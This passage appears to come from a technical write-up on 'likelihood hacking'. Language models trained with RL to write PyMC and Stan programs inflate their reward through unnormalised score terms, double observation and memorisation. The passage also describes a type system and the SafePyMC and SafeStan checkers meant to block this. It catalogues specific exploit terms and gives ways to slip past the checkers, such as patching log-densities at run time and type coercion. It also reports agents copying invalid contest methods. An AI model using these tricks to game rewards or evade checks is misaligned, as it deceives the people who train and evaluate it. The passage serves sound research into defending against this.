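On every dataset, the program's reward exceeds its counterpart's by exactly log M, which is negative when M is below one. For example, if a program observes a Gaussian point twice with σ = 1, its counterpart is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.71, and the program's reward is 1.27 nats per point lower. At σ = 0.282, M is one, so the program is not a hack by the definition. It is equivalent to a Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 0.2.

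Likelihood hacking doesn't always raise the reward, as Karwowski and colleagues also note. Even an M above one doesn't guarantee a gain over the program the attacker started from. With the Gaussian at σ = 0.1, a point at the mean has a log-density of 1.38, and observing it twice doubles this to 2.77. But a point 0.3 from the mean has a log-density of −3.12, and observing it twice lowers this to −6.23.

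Programs with M below one belong in the definition because their scores are not comparable with those of programs where M equals one, so a good model could score lower than a worse one. Training is unlikely to favour them, though. The danger comes from programs that make M large, and the effect compounds with each data point. Observing ten Gaussian points twice each at σ = 0.1 gives an M of about 32,000.

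### Training on three coin flips

To see whether training finds such programs, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, to write PyMC programs for three binary data points. For each prompt they drew a random bias, flipped the coin three times, and scored 160 programs on the same flips. They used five prompts per training step, for a total of 800 requested programs. Unlike in the game above, the reward was the log-likelihood of the training data. They estimated Z with sequential Monte Carlo, which gradually moves a population of weighted samples from the prior to the posterior.

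Many exploits are easy to recognise when the data are binary. For an honest program, Z(y) is the probability of a dataset, so it is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most 0. If the estimate is right, a positive reward therefore means that M, the sum of Z(y) over all datasets, exceeds 1. A reward of zero or less does not show that a program is honest. The program that copied the flips into its own probabilities gets 0 nats, which is more than the honest uniform-bias program can get on any dataset. To catch such cases, Karwowski and colleagues estimated Z for all eight datasets, added up the estimates, and flagged a program if the total was outside roughly 0.95 to 1.05.

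| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with positive reward | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the reward cap of 20 nats | 5 | 12 |
| Programs with pm.Potential | 804 | 606 |

The construct in the last row, pm.Potential, adds an arbitrary term to the log-weight, like the score instruction. Every program with a reward above 3 nats used an added score. The catalogue of exploits includes these:

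| Pattern | Term added to the log-weight | Reward in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | about 9.21 | 8.39 |
| Power of p, labelled "bias_prior" | −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶) | 20 (cap) |
| Softplus | log(1 + exp(−10 × log-odds of p)) | 20 (cap) |
| Log-reciprocal | −log(p + 10⁻⁶) − log(1 − p + 10⁻⁶) | 11.08 |
| Link between two latent variables | log of the ratio of two separately drawn probabilities | 9.83 |
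| Switch | +10 if p is near 1/2, otherwise −1000 | 5.36 |
| Data length | log(3 + 1), about 1.39 | −0.51 |

Most of these terms reward particular values of the unknown bias p, regardless of the data. The log-reciprocal term adds at least 1.39 nats, and nearly 14 at the extremes of p. It appeared independently in three programs across both runs. The switch forces p to be about one half, where all eight datasets are equally likely, so its reward of 5.36 nats implies an M of about 1,700. The data-length bonus multiplies M by 4 but leaves the reward negative, so a filter that checked only for positive rewards would miss it.

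Another program observed the flips twice and also added a score. The second observation used a uniform distribution, whose density is 1 at both 0 and 1, so it had no effect and only the added score changed the result.

Some exploits resemble normal statistical practice. Their labels included "regularisation" and "smoothness", names people give to legitimate penalty terms. The model has presumably seen such code and may only be reproducing its labels, which are not evidence of an attempt to deceive. In a related experiment on linear regression in PyMC, a program added log(σ) − 1 to the log-weight, with a comment that this would "improve identifiability". Here σ is the unknown noise level, and its half-Cauchy prior is so heavy-tailed that the mean is infinite. The added term multiplies each weight by σ/e, and averaging that over the prior makes M infinite.

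### How strong the evidence is

Exploits appeared quickly. Karwowski and colleagues checked between five and ten programs every five steps, and at step 5 of each run, one of the eight they checked was not normalised. The catalogue contains even earlier examples, including a program with a reward of 7.62 nats from step 0, apparently before the first update.

An exploit at step 0 is consistent with how untrained models behave. A heuristic classifier flagged 11 of 1,400 outputs (0.79%) from seven untrained language models. At that rate, a step with 800 programs would contain about six exploits, so training only had to make existing exploits more likely.

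It is less clear how much more likely training made such programs. In the proceedings version of their abstract, Karwowski and colleagues write that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". In another version, they claim only that exploits appeared in both runs within the first few steps, which the data support better. Programs with pm.Potential made up 4.6% and 3.6% of valid programs in the two runs, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the baseline of 0.79%. The baseline counts all outputs, a quarter of which did not compile, and the seven untrained models did not include Qwen3-4B. The baseline classifier also looked for more than one kind of exploit. When Karwowski and colleagues enumerated all the datasets for 961 programs sampled from six runs without a safety checker, only 11 (1.1%) were not normalised.

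The highest failure rates in the periodic checks, 12.5% and 20%, represent only one or two programs each, because each check covered at most ten. A numerical audit of 108 programs with positive rewards from the two runs, including two from interrupted final steps, confirmed likelihood hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. An honest program's true log-likelihood cannot be positive, so any honest programs among the 22 must have received positive rewards because of errors in the estimate of Z.

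Exploits stayed rare, which is somewhat surprising given how strongly the algorithm should reinforce them. This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If 159 programs receive −2 nats and one receives the cap of 20, the exploit gets an advantage of about 21.9 and each of the others gets −0.14. Rewards for programs without an exploit rarely differ by more than a few nats. Exploits might have taken over in longer runs, but these runs lasted fewer than 30 steps, which is too few to tell.

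The prompt also helped the model find them by listing pm.Potential and pm.DensityDist, which accepts a custom density, among the allowed constructs. A model without this hint might have taken longer, but both are documented features of PyMC, so a model that writes PyMC code probably knows them.

### Training on linear regression in Stan

In a second experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, for 200 steps to write Stan programs for a regression with one covariate and one unknown slope. This time the reward used held-out data. For each new point (x, y), they computed

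log Z(training data and (x, y)) − log Z(training data)

and averaged the result over eight points. For an honest program, this is the log-density that it predicts for the new point after learning from the training data. The subtraction cancels any constant bonus, so the 9.21-nat trick would earn nothing here. It does not cancel a term that grows with every data point.

At epoch 88, one program received a reward of 1841.57, while the average was −2.86. It contained no likelihood and added the sum of the squared residuals (the gaps between the observed and predicted values of y) to the log-weight. A Gaussian likelihood would subtract a multiple of that sum, so this program's reward rose as its fit got worse. Its Z is infinite when integrated over all slopes, and the reward was finite only because the evaluation used a bounded range of slopes. Programs that did the same thing had already appeared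 in batches 10 and 28. Others scored the data twice or multiplied the log-density by a negative number.

A program whose data distribution sums to one could not match this. The noise in the data had a standard deviation of 2.3, so even a perfect model would average only about −2.25 nats per point. The average program was already within roughly 0.6 nats of that limit.

Yet the model did not learn to hack consistently. Karwowski and colleagues tracked the share of prompt groups that contained at least one hacking program and the share of the reward that came from hacking. They fitted a trend to each:

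| Measure | Estimated slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a hacking program | 0.068 | −0.002 to 0.138 |
| Share of reward from hacking | 0.014 | −0.007 to 0.036 |

Both slopes are positive, but both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no increase. The variety of the outputs also collapsed, with only about 5% of the programs distinct by the end, and the average reward levelled off. Karwowski and colleagues regard this collapse as the main obstacle to learning the exploits, though they caution that their records cannot isolate the cause. The penalties may also have contributed. At the start of training, a program that failed to compile lost 500 points, while the settings capped rewards at 50, so avoiding errors mattered far more than hacking.

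The prompts weaken the evidence further. In one of them, the model read that "a compact high-score pattern can use unnormalized log density terms" and saw an example that scored each data point under two Gaussians, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues made sure that the examples in the prompts were not high-scoring exploits. This one isn't, because its predicted density for a new point integrates to only 0.36, which lowers its score by about one nat. But the density is still unnormalised, and the example demonstrates both an arbitrary score and double counting. Some of the exploits that scored data twice may be variations on this example rather than independent discoveries.

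The two experiments therefore show that ordinary sampling and training produce programs with enormous false likelihoods, but not how often a model would end up writing them.

### A contest with the same flaw

Unnormalised likelihoods also appear outside reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a contest to train the best language model within strict limits on size and training time. The contest scored models in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. A lower score is better. *Parameter Golf*, a participant's account, describes how the best score improved from 1.22 to 1.06 over six weeks, during which some entries claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0.

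These entries combined a neural network, which predicts tokens of one or more bytes, with a classical compression method that predicts single bytes. To put both on the same scale, the entries took each token of n bytes and probability p and gave each of its bytes the probability p^(1/n). The product over the token's bytes is still p, but the probabilities of the alternative bytes at a given position no longer have to sum to one. Suppose four two-byte tokens are possible, each with probability 1/4 and a different first byte. Each first byte then gets a probability of 1/2, and the four probabilities sum to 2. With the mathematics corrected, the method did worse than the baseline.

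The contestants were people, most of whom used coding agents, and leaderboard pressure was enough to spread invalid methods. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that when entries outside the guidelines scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept pursuing it. OpenAI does not say how many of those entries had probabilities that summed to more than one.

### Arbitrary scores in common languages

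PyMC and Stan are not unusual in letting a program add to its own likelihood. Karwowski and colleagues list at least one way to do it in each of eight widely used languages or language families:

| Language | Construct | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| PyMC | pm.Potential, custom log-densities | Any term in the log-weight |
| Stan | target += | Any term in the log-weight |
| NumPyro | numpyro.factor | Any term in the log-weight |
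| Pyro | pyro.factor | Any term in the log-weight |
| WebPPL | factor | Any term in the log-weight |
| Turing.jl | @addlogprob! | Any term in the log-weight |
| Gen.jl | Custom distributions | A density supplied by the user |
| BUGS and JAGS | "Zeros" or "ones" trick | A likelihood encoded as an invented observation |

Statisticians have good reasons to use these constructs. Stan has no built-in operator for finite mixtures, for example, so people write them with `target +=`. A score can also express a prior or expert knowledge that the language has no built-in distribution for.

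The zeros trick in the last row needs no scoring instruction, like the observed constants in the previous section. The program observes an invented data point, 0, from a Poisson distribution with rate r, which multiplies the weight by e⁻ʳ. Because observations can act as scores, the safe language that Karwowski and colleagues propose bans free scores and also restricts what a program may observe.

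## A language in which every program is a normalised model

The safe language that Karwowski and colleagues propose is a restricted version of a small probabilistic language. Its type checker accepts only programs whose total data mass M is one. It checks the program text without running the program or using any data.

### Two lists of variables

The checker keeps two separate lists of names. The parameter list, written Γ, holds everything the program may use freely, such as the covariate x in a regression of y on x, random values the program has drawn, and the results of earlier calculations. The data list, written Δ, holds the data points that the program has yet to observe. The typing rules derive three kinds of statement:

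- Γ ⊢ t : T means that the expression t has type T.
- Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T) means that D is a probability distribution over values of type T.
- Γ; Δ ⊢ p : P(T) means that the program p consumes the data points in Δ and returns a random value of type T.

Δ appears only in the third kind, so no expression or distribution can refer to a data point before the program has observed it. This already rules out the coin-experiment program that used each flip as its own probability.

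The larger language lets a program add two densities, which doubles M. The safe language drops that operation but keeps mix(t; D₁, D₂), which gives the two distributions the weights w and 1 − w, where w = 1/(1 + eᵗ). The weights are positive and sum to one for every t. The semantics also repairs invalid parameters. A zero or negative standard deviation in a Gaussian becomes 1, a Bernoulli probability below 0 becomes 0, and one above 1 becomes 1. Without these repairs, bernoulli(3) would not be a distribution.

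### The rules for observe, let and if

The rule for observe handles exactly one data point:

```
if    Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T)
then  Γ; y : T ⊢ observe(y, D) : P(T)
```

The first argument must be a name from the data list. A program therefore cannot observe a constant, which rules out the zeros trick and every other way of disguising a score as an observation. The score instruction has no typing rule, so the checker rejects any program that contains it.

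After the observation, observe returns the value of y as an ordinary parameter. The program can then calculate with it, but it cannot observe it again. Time series models need this feature, because they predict each value from the ones before:

```
let a = observe(y1, gauss(0, 1)) in
observe(y2, gauss(a, 1))
```

The rule for let divides the data between two parts of a program:

```
if    Γ; Δ₁ ⊢ p₁ : P(U)   and   Γ, v : U; Δ₂ ⊢ p₂ : P(T)
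then  Γ; Δ₁ ⊔ Δ₂ ⊢ let v = p₁ in p₂ : P(T)
```

The symbol ⊔ joins two lists that have no name in common. If both parts observed y, the lists would overlap and the rule would not apply, so the checker rejects programs that observe a variable twice.

A program cannot leave data out either. The rules for return and sample apply only when the data list is empty, so a data point that no observe consumes makes the program ill-typed. A type system is affine if each resource may be used at most once and linear if each must be used exactly once. Karwowski and colleagues describe their treatment of data as affine, but their rules are linear. The theorem below requires linearity, because a program that ignored one coin flip would have M = 2 and one that ignored a real number would have an infinite M.

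The rule for if deals with branches:

```
if    Γ; Δ₀ ⊢ p₀ : P(2)   and   Γ; Δ ⊢ p₁ : P(T)   and   Γ; Δ ⊢ p₂ : P(T)
then  Γ; Δ₀ ⊔ Δ ⊢ if p₀ then p₁ else p₂ : P(T)
```

Here P(2) is the type of a program that returns one of two values. Both branches must consume the same data Δ. This excludes Jacobs's height program, in which one branch skipped the measurement. The condition p₀ can be a random draw or depend on data the program has already observed, but it cannot inspect an unobserved data point.

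### Why M is one

The theorem states that if Γ; Δ ⊢ p : P(T) holds in the safe language, then for every setting of the parameters

M = ∫ Z(y) dλ(y) = 1

The proof is an induction like the one for the toy arithmetic language, with one check for each of the five ways to form a program. The checks for return(t) and sample(D) are immediate because these programs consume no data and have total weight one.

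For observe(y, D), the marginal likelihood Z(y) is the density of D at y. D is a probability distribution, so its density integrates to one. This step would fail if D could depend on y. For example, observing y from gauss(y, 1) gives every y the density 0.40, so the integral over y is infinite.

The let case takes a few more steps. Here y₁ is the data that p₁ consumes, and y₂ is the data that p₂ consumes.

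1. For fixed y₁, the first part p₁ defines a measure μ over its results u. The total weight of μ is Z₁(y₁), the marginal likelihood of p₁.
2. The second part runs with v set to u, and the semantics of let averages over u: Z(y₁, y₂) = ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) μ(du).
3. Integrating over all the data gives M = ∫ ∫ [∫ Z₂(u, y₂) μ(du)] dy₂ dy₁.
4. Swapping the two inner integrals gives M = ∫ ∫ [∫ Z₂(u, y₂) dy₂] μ(du) dy₁.
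5. The bracket is now the total data mass of p₂ with v set to u, which is one by the induction hypothesis.
6. What remains is M = ∫ μ(all results) dy₁ = ∫ Z₁(y₁) dy₁, which is one by the induction hypothesis for p₁.

Step 4 swaps the order of integration using Tonelli's theorem for s-finite measures. Step 3 depends on the ban on shared data. If both parts observed the same y, there would be only one integral, ∫ Z₁(y) Z₂(y) dy, which can take almost any value. The theorem has to cover every parameter setting because, in step 5, the second part runs with whatever value the first part returned. In the time series example, the density of y₂ integrates to one for each value of y₁, and then the density of y₁ does too.

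For if, suppose that the condition returns "yes" with weight a(y₀) and "no" with weight b(y₀), where y₀ is the data it consumes. Then

Z(y₀, y) = a(y₀) Z₁(y) + b(y₀) Z₂(y)

By the induction hypothesis, the integrals of Z₁ and Z₂ over y are both 1, which leaves a(y₀) + b(y₀). This sum is the total weight of the condition, and its integral over y₀ is 1.

Karwowski and colleagues give a two-component mixture as an example of a safe program with a branch:

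```
if sample(bernoulli(0.5))
then observe(y, gauss(0, 1))
else observe(y, gauss(0, 10))
```

The condition consumes no data, so a and b are simply 1/2 each. Both branches observe y, and

Z(y) = ½ N(y; 0, 1) + ½ N(y; 0, 10)

Each Gaussian integrates to one, so M = ½ + ½ = 1. Compared with a program that uses only gauss(0, 1), the mixture gains 9.4 nats when y is 5 but loses 0.6 nats when y is 0, because each Gaussian has only half the weight.

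### What the reward gains

Let h again be the true density of the data, and q = Z/M the honest counterpart of a program with a finite, positive M. Combining the previous section's two formulas gives the expected reward on fresh data:

E[log Z(y)] = E[log h(y)] + log M − KL(h ‖ q)

An optimiser can increase the expected reward by improving the fit, which lowers the KL divergence, or by increasing M. Improvements in fit end when the divergence reaches zero, but M has no upper limit. In the safe language log M is always zero, so the optimiser can only improve the fit. The expected reward then has a maximum, E[log h(y)], which a program reaches only if q equals h (except possibly on a set of measure zero). For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the maximum is −0.61 nats per flip.

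That ceiling applies to the average over many datasets, but normalisation also limits how far a program can exceed it by luck. If the data come from h, the average of q(y)/h(y) is at most one, because h cancels in the integral. By Markov's inequality, a program fixed before the data are drawn therefore has at most an e⁻ᵗ chance of beating the true density by t nats or more. For 10 nats, that is 1 in 22,000. The guarantee is weaker for the best of many programs scored on the same data. With a million programs, the bound allows the best one to beat the true density by nearly 14 nats through luck.

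### Exploits that leave M at one

The theorem does not stop a program from memorising data. If the training data include the value 1.37, a program can observe it from a Gaussian with mean 1.37 and standard deviation 10⁻⁶, which scores 12.9 nats. A standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ scores 229 nats. The density still integrates to one, so the program is well-typed. With binary data the gain is smaller because no probability exceeds one, but a program with the three coin flips hard-coded could still assign them probability one and score 0 nats, the maximum.

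This is why the game that Karwowski and colleagues define scores programs on held-out data that the attacker has not seen. A new value will almost certainly miss the spike at 1.37, where the density is high. But an attacker can hedge by using if to choose at random between the memorised values and an honest model. With eight training points and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, this scores about 102 nats on the training data and loses at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, on any other dataset. Held-out data therefore remove the benefit of memorising but barely lower the score for it. The data also need to be new each time, because if training keeps using one held-out set, the rewards gradually reveal which values it contains.

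The inputs can also contain the answer. Suppose the program must predict a price in euros, and one of the covariates is the same price in dollars. A very narrow Gaussian around the converted price has M = 1 for every dollar price and scores extremely well even on fresh data, but the prediction is useless. The theorem takes the division into parameters and data as given, so the designers must ensure that the parameters do not contain the answer.

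Rounded data cause a subtler problem. If the heights in a dataset are whole numbers of centimetres, a program can mix 100 Gaussians, one at each whole number from 121 to 220, each with standard deviation 10⁻⁶. It scores about 8.3 nats per height, even on fresh data, because new heights are also whole numbers. An ordinary Gaussian with a standard deviation of 7 cm averages only about −3.4 nats. Making the 100 Gaussians narrower would raise the program's score without limit. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes the same effect in image models, where continuous densities fitted to discrete data can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods even on test data. The KL argument does not exclude this because it assumes that the true distribution has a density, and the distribution of rounded data has none with respect to length.

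The usual remedy is to add random noise to each value before scoring, spread evenly over the width of the rounding step. For a whole number x and noise u between 0 and 1, *Flow++* (2019) uses the inequality

E[log q(x + u)] ≤ log ∫₀¹ q(x + u) du

The integral on the right is the probability the model gives to the interval from x to x + 1. It is at most one, so the average reward per value cannot be positive, however narrow the spikes. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes adding noise as standard practice. The evaluator has to add the noise, because a program written for a high score would leave it out. Alternatively, the designers can declare the heights discrete, so that no height can have a likelihood above one.

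Finally, M = 1 does not guarantee that Z(y) is finite for every y. Suppose a program draws g from a standard Gaussian and observes y from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation |g|. At y = 0 the density is 0.40/|g|, and its average over g is infinite, so Z(0) is infinite. Z is finite at every other y, and M is still 1 because a single point has length zero. Karwowski and colleagues note that safe programs can have such points, but do not regard them as a problem because data drawn from a distribution with a density almost never fall on them. Rounded data can, but adding noise helps here too.

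### What the proof assumes

The formal language uses exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose a program computes a standard deviation as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This is positive in the semantics but rounds to zero in standard double-precision arithmetic. An interpreter that followed the repair rule for Gaussians would then replace the zero with 1 and return a very different likelihood from the one in the theorem.

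The language also has no recursion and no functions that take other functions as arguments. Karwowski and colleagues point out that recursion could make it undecidable whether a program uses each data point exactly once. Recursion would also allow programs that sometimes run forever, and such a program can have M below one if runs that never finish carry no weight.

Designers can extend the language with built-in operations that combine distributions, such as convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent values. The proof also assumes that each such operation turns probability densities into probability densities. If an operation's formula is wrong, every program that uses it may have the wrong M, and the type checker will still accept those programs. The library of distributions is therefore part of the trusted base unless someone proves each entry correct.

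### Earlier designs

The idea that machine-written models should be normalised is older than reinforcement learning on likelihoods. Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, search for programs by sampling from a posterior distribution over a whole language. They require three conditions:

- The prior probabilities of all programs in the language sum to one.
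- The likelihood of each program sums or integrates to one over all datasets, which is the same requirement as M = 1.
- For each dataset, there is a finite upper bound on the likelihood that any program can give it.

Saad and colleagues' language for time series meets the second condition almost automatically, because every program in it describes a multivariate Gaussian. A program specifies only the covariance, built from a few components such as linear trends and periodic patterns. To meet the third condition, they give every data point extra noise with a variance of at least 0.01, so no data point can have a density above 3.99, or a log density above 1.38 nats.

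This bound limits the gain from memorised values and excludes infinite likelihoods, which the safe language does not do. It has to suit the data, though, because a variance of 0.01 means something different in metres than in kilometres. The larger difference is in scope, since Saad and colleagues can verify their conditions for a small language designed for one kind of data, while Karwowski and colleagues want a general-purpose language that stays safe when an adversary writes the programs.

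SlicStan, a redesign of Stan, has a type system for a different purpose. In *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan*, Gorinova, Gordon and Sutton (2018) give each variable one of three levels: data, model, or generated quantity. Information may flow from data to model and from model to generated quantities, but not backwards. They prove that in a well-typed program, data cannot depend on the unknown parameters and generated quantities cannot affect the density. The compiler uses the levels to sort statements into the blocks that Stan requires. *Conditional independence by typing* (2020) refines the system so that Stan can simulate more of the variables instead of inferring them.

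None of this constrains M. The meaning of a SlicStan program is an unnormalised log-density, stored in the variable `target`, and a well-typed program can add 100 to `target`. Because data may flow into the model, the program can also contain the line `y ~ normal(y, 0.001)`, which gives every y a density of about 399.

Many inference algorithms rely on a second program, the guide, to propose values for the unknowns. If the guide never proposes some values that are possible under the model, the algorithm can miss part of the answer. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021) uses types to certify absolute continuity, which means that one measure gives positive weight to every set that has positive weight under the other. Multiplying all the weights by 100 does not change which sets have positive weight, so a program can pass this check and still have the wrong M.

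*Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) comes closer by using separate types for probability distributions and general measures. "Affine" has a different sense in that paper, meaning that a program may skip a random draw if nothing uses the result. This is safe for a probability distribution, whose total mass is one, but skipping a score would change the weight of the run. The safe language relies on a similar distinction when it requires the type Prob(T) for every distribution, but it removes general measures altogether and also controls how often a program uses each data point.

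The closest parallel that Karwowski and colleagues mention is probabilistic circuits, which are models rather than programming languages and combine simple distributions through a network of sums and products. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs to each product involve different variables, much as the two parts of a let must consume different data. In a smooth circuit, the inputs to each sum involve the same variables, like the two branches of an if. These conditions let an integral over the whole circuit be split into integrals over its parts, and the proof of M = 1 proceeds the same way. However, the second part of a let can depend on values from the first, whereas the inputs to a decomposable product are independent factors.

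### The cost for honest modellers

The rules forbid score terms, which have legitimate uses, as the previous section showed. They also forbid observing a variable more than once, which can be legitimate, for example in nested inference, where one model contains another inference problem. (Measuring the same person's height twice is still allowed, since it produces two data points.) The type system is sound but incomplete, since it rejects some programs that have M = 1, such as one that multiplies the weight by 2 and later by 1/2.

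Karwowski and colleagues accept that trusted modellers do not need the restrictions, but argue that under adversarial optimisation, any relaxation can become a new way to attack the reward. They also argue that the loss from the restrictions is moderate, and estimate that between 62% and 79.5% of the Stan models they collected would fit the rules with few or no changes.

This reply is stronger for some constructs than for others. A flat prior over all real numbers does not belong in a likelihood reward, because it makes M infinite no matter who writes it. A custom prior that integrates to one does not do this, and the designers could add it to the language as a built-in distribution after proving that it is normalised. A statistician would find it tedious to depend on the designers for every new distribution, but this matters much less when a model in training writes the programs. Karwowski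 and colleagues leave more flexible rules, such as restricted forms of scoring and repeated use of data, to future work.

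## Checking generated PyMC and Stan programs

The safe language is too small for practical modelling, and language models already write PyMC and Stan. Karwowski and colleagues therefore built two checkers that apply the safe language's rules to PyMC and Stan programs. SafePyMC inspects the model that a PyMC program builds, while SafeStan checks the text of a Stan program before it runs.

### SafePyMC

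A PyMC program is a Python function that creates a model object. This object is a graph of the random variables, the data and any extra score terms. SafePyMC inspects the graph before inference starts, and rejects the program if the graph

- contains a pm.Potential term,
- uses a custom log-density (DensityDist or CustomDist), or
- fails to attach its observations to the supplied data.

The graph shows only what the Python code has produced, and Python lets a program alter almost any object at run time. For example, a program could replace PyMC's formula for the Gaussian log-density with one that returns 5 nats more, and the graph would still show an ordinary Gaussian. If the checker runs in the same process, the program could alter the checker too. Banning particular tricks always leaves others available, so SafePyMC cannot be sound, and Karwowski and colleagues do not present it as a complete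 defence.

The three rules also exclude fewer faulty programs than the safe language does. They allow the earlier program that used each coin flip as its own probability, because it has no added score, uses a standard Bernoulli distribution and observes the supplied data. The flips inside its formula appear in the finished graph as ordinary constants. The rules also allow a program to observe the same flips under two standard distributions.

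### SafeStan's rules

Stan is easier to check because its syntax is more restricted. A Stan program declares its data and parameters in separate blocks. In the model block, a statement such as `y ~ normal(mu, 1)` adds the log-density of y to a running total called `target`, which is the log-weight of the run.

SafeStan is a modified version of stanc3, the Stan compiler. The person who runs it names the protected variables, which correspond to the data list Δ of the safe language, while other inputs, such as covariates, correspond to Γ. jkarwowski's *SafeStan (SStan) for stanc3*, the project's documentation, lists most of the rules below, and the instructions for a later compatibility study add a few details. The last column gives M for a program that breaks the rule but is otherwise honest.

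| Rule | Example of a violation | M |
|---|---|---|
| No direct changes to the log-weight | `target += 1000` | e¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Each protected variable appears exactly once on the left of `~` | `y ~ normal(0, 0.1)` written twice | 2.8 |
| The left side is a plain variable name | `log(y) ~ normal(0, 1)` for positive y | 1.65 |
| No use of a protected variable before its observation | `y ~ normal(y, 1)` | infinite |
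| Only built-in distributions | A custom density that is twice a Gaussian | 2 |
| Each parameter has exactly one `~` statement | A slope with no prior | infinite |
| No use of a parameter before its `~` statement | `a ~ normal(b, 1); b ~ normal(a, 1)` | infinite |
| No observations or priors inside loops | `y ~ normal(0, 0.1)` repeated five times | 113 |
| Both branches of an if have the same `~` effects | Only one branch observes a real-valued y | infinite |

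Once observed, a protected variable becomes an ordinary value, as in the safe language. The first rule excludes the regression program that scored 1841.57.

The safe language has no counterpart to the parameter rules because its sample(D) always draws from a proper distribution. A Stan parameter has weight 1 everywhere until a `~` statement gives it a density, so a missing prior is a flat prior. The ban on loops also affects ordinary programs, because Stan users often loop over the data points and apply a `~` statement to each. They have to replace the loop with a single statement about the whole vector, such as `y ~ normal(beta * X, sigma)`.

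The compatibility study's instructions also ban `reject()`, which discards a run. If a program discards half its runs regardless of the data, its M is 1/2.

### From the theorem to the compiler

Karwowski and colleagues designed SafeStan so that every program that passes its full check is normalised. But the theorem that M is one applies to the formal language, and no proof shows that SafeStan's code implements the typing rules correctly. Such a proof would need to cover arrays, declared parameters and other features that the formal language lacks. Three examples show how a program could follow all the published rules and still have the wrong M.

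The mildest case is a common way to write a prior for a noise level, in which the program declares `sigma` as positive and adds `sigma ~ normal(0, 1)`. Half of that Gaussian lies below zero, and Stan does not rescale the rest, so M is 1/2. This lowers the reward by 0.69 nats, so training should not favour it, but an honest model that uses it scores lower than it should.

A more useful trick for an attacker is to exploit Stan's automatic conversion of integers to real numbers, which lets a program observe a coin flip with `y ~ normal(0, 0.001)`. The density at 0 is 399, so M is about 399. The safe language excludes this program because its observe rule requires the data point and the distribution to have the same type. SafeStan's published rules don't mention this case, although the code may handle it.

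The third problem comes from a Stan default rather than the program text. When Stan evaluates a `~` statement, it leaves out additive constants by default because sampling from a posterior does not require them. For `y ~ normal(mu, 1)` with an unknown mu, it omits −0.92 nats, which raises M to 2.51. Karwowski and colleagues switched this default off in the regression experiment. According to its documentation, SafeStan does not yet generate its own trusted log-likelihood, so designers have to set this correctly in separate scoring code.

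Fuzzing, which tests software on large numbers of generated inputs, could search for more programs that SafeStan wrongly accepts. ProbCompCert's verified compiler for a subset of Stan addresses a later step, the translation of source text into running code. In April 2026 the SafeStan repository had no published releases, and the conference paper from August still calls it a prototype.

### Tests on generated programs

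Karwowski and colleagues tested SafePyMC on programs from earlier training runs. They also used SafeStan and a language-model judge to penalise programs during new runs.

| Test | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafePyMC on selected exploits | 20 | Rejected all 20 |
| SafePyMC on an honest baseline | 1 | Accepted it |
| SafePyMC on valid training records | 37,339 | Rejected all 116 with positive reward |
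| SafeStan during training | 4,800 | Penalised 8 |
| Language-model judge during training | 9,600 | Penalised 3 |
| Exact audit, six runs without a checker | 961 | 11 not normalised |
| Exact audit, three runs with a checker | 638 | None not normalised |

The 20 exploits came from the programs with the highest rewards, which usually used pm.Potential. Rejecting them mainly confirms that the ban on pm.Potential works. The test included only one honest program, a coin model with a uniform prior, so it provides almost no evidence about false alarms. A checker that wrongly rejected half of all honest programs would still have an even chance of passing.

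The 37,339 records are a much larger sample, but Karwowski and colleagues report only what happened to the 116 programs with positive reward. SafePyMC's first rule also rejects more than 1,300 programs from the two main runs that contained pm.Potential but had a reward of zero or less. Some of these are real exploits, like the data-length bonus, while others may contain harmless terms. The numerical audit left 22 of the positive-reward programs unresolved, so some rejections in that group could also be false alarms.

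### SafeStan during training

The SafeStan run lasted 12 training steps. The model wrote PyMC, and a translator converted the programs to Stan for checking. Of the 4,800 programs, 250 failed to run as PyMC, and the translator handled all the others. The check had two stages, a simple search for suspicious words and a lightweight version of SafeStan. The full compiler check was switched off.

Five of the eight penalties came from the word search, which found `pm.Potential` in comments. Comments don't affect a program's likelihood, so the mentions themselves were false alarms. The lightweight checker caught the other three programs. One changed `target`, one had branches that depended on the data, and one did both.

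The reward comes from the PyMC program but the check applies to its Stan translation, so the translator becomes part of the trusted base. If the translator drops or repairs an exploit, the checker approves a different program from the one that was rewarded. A program that cannot be translated also keeps its full reward. No program benefited from this in the 12-step run, but longer training could favour PyMC features that have no Stan equivalent. Giving untranslatable programs no reward would prevent this, but it would also reject some legitimate programs.

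The published abstract states that SafeStan "suppresses LH under optimisation pressure" (LH is likelihood hacking), but the run does not establish this. If pm.Potential had been as common as in the two main runs, about 160 to 210 of the 4,550 working programs would have contained it. Yet the checker and the word search, which flagged even comments, together found only eight suspicious programs. The run apparently contained few exploits to suppress, and eight penalties are unlikely to explain why there were so few. A fair test would compare runs that differ only in whether the checker is active, and Karwowski and colleagues report no such comparison. In the body of the paper, they conclude more modestly that the runs "establish integration and rejection behaviour".

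The exact audit is also weaker than it looks, because only 218 of its 638 programs come from runs with SafeStan. The other 420 come from runs with the judge. If 1.1% of programs were not normalised, as in the runs without a checker, a sample of 218 would still contain no such programs about 8% of the time.

### A language model as judge

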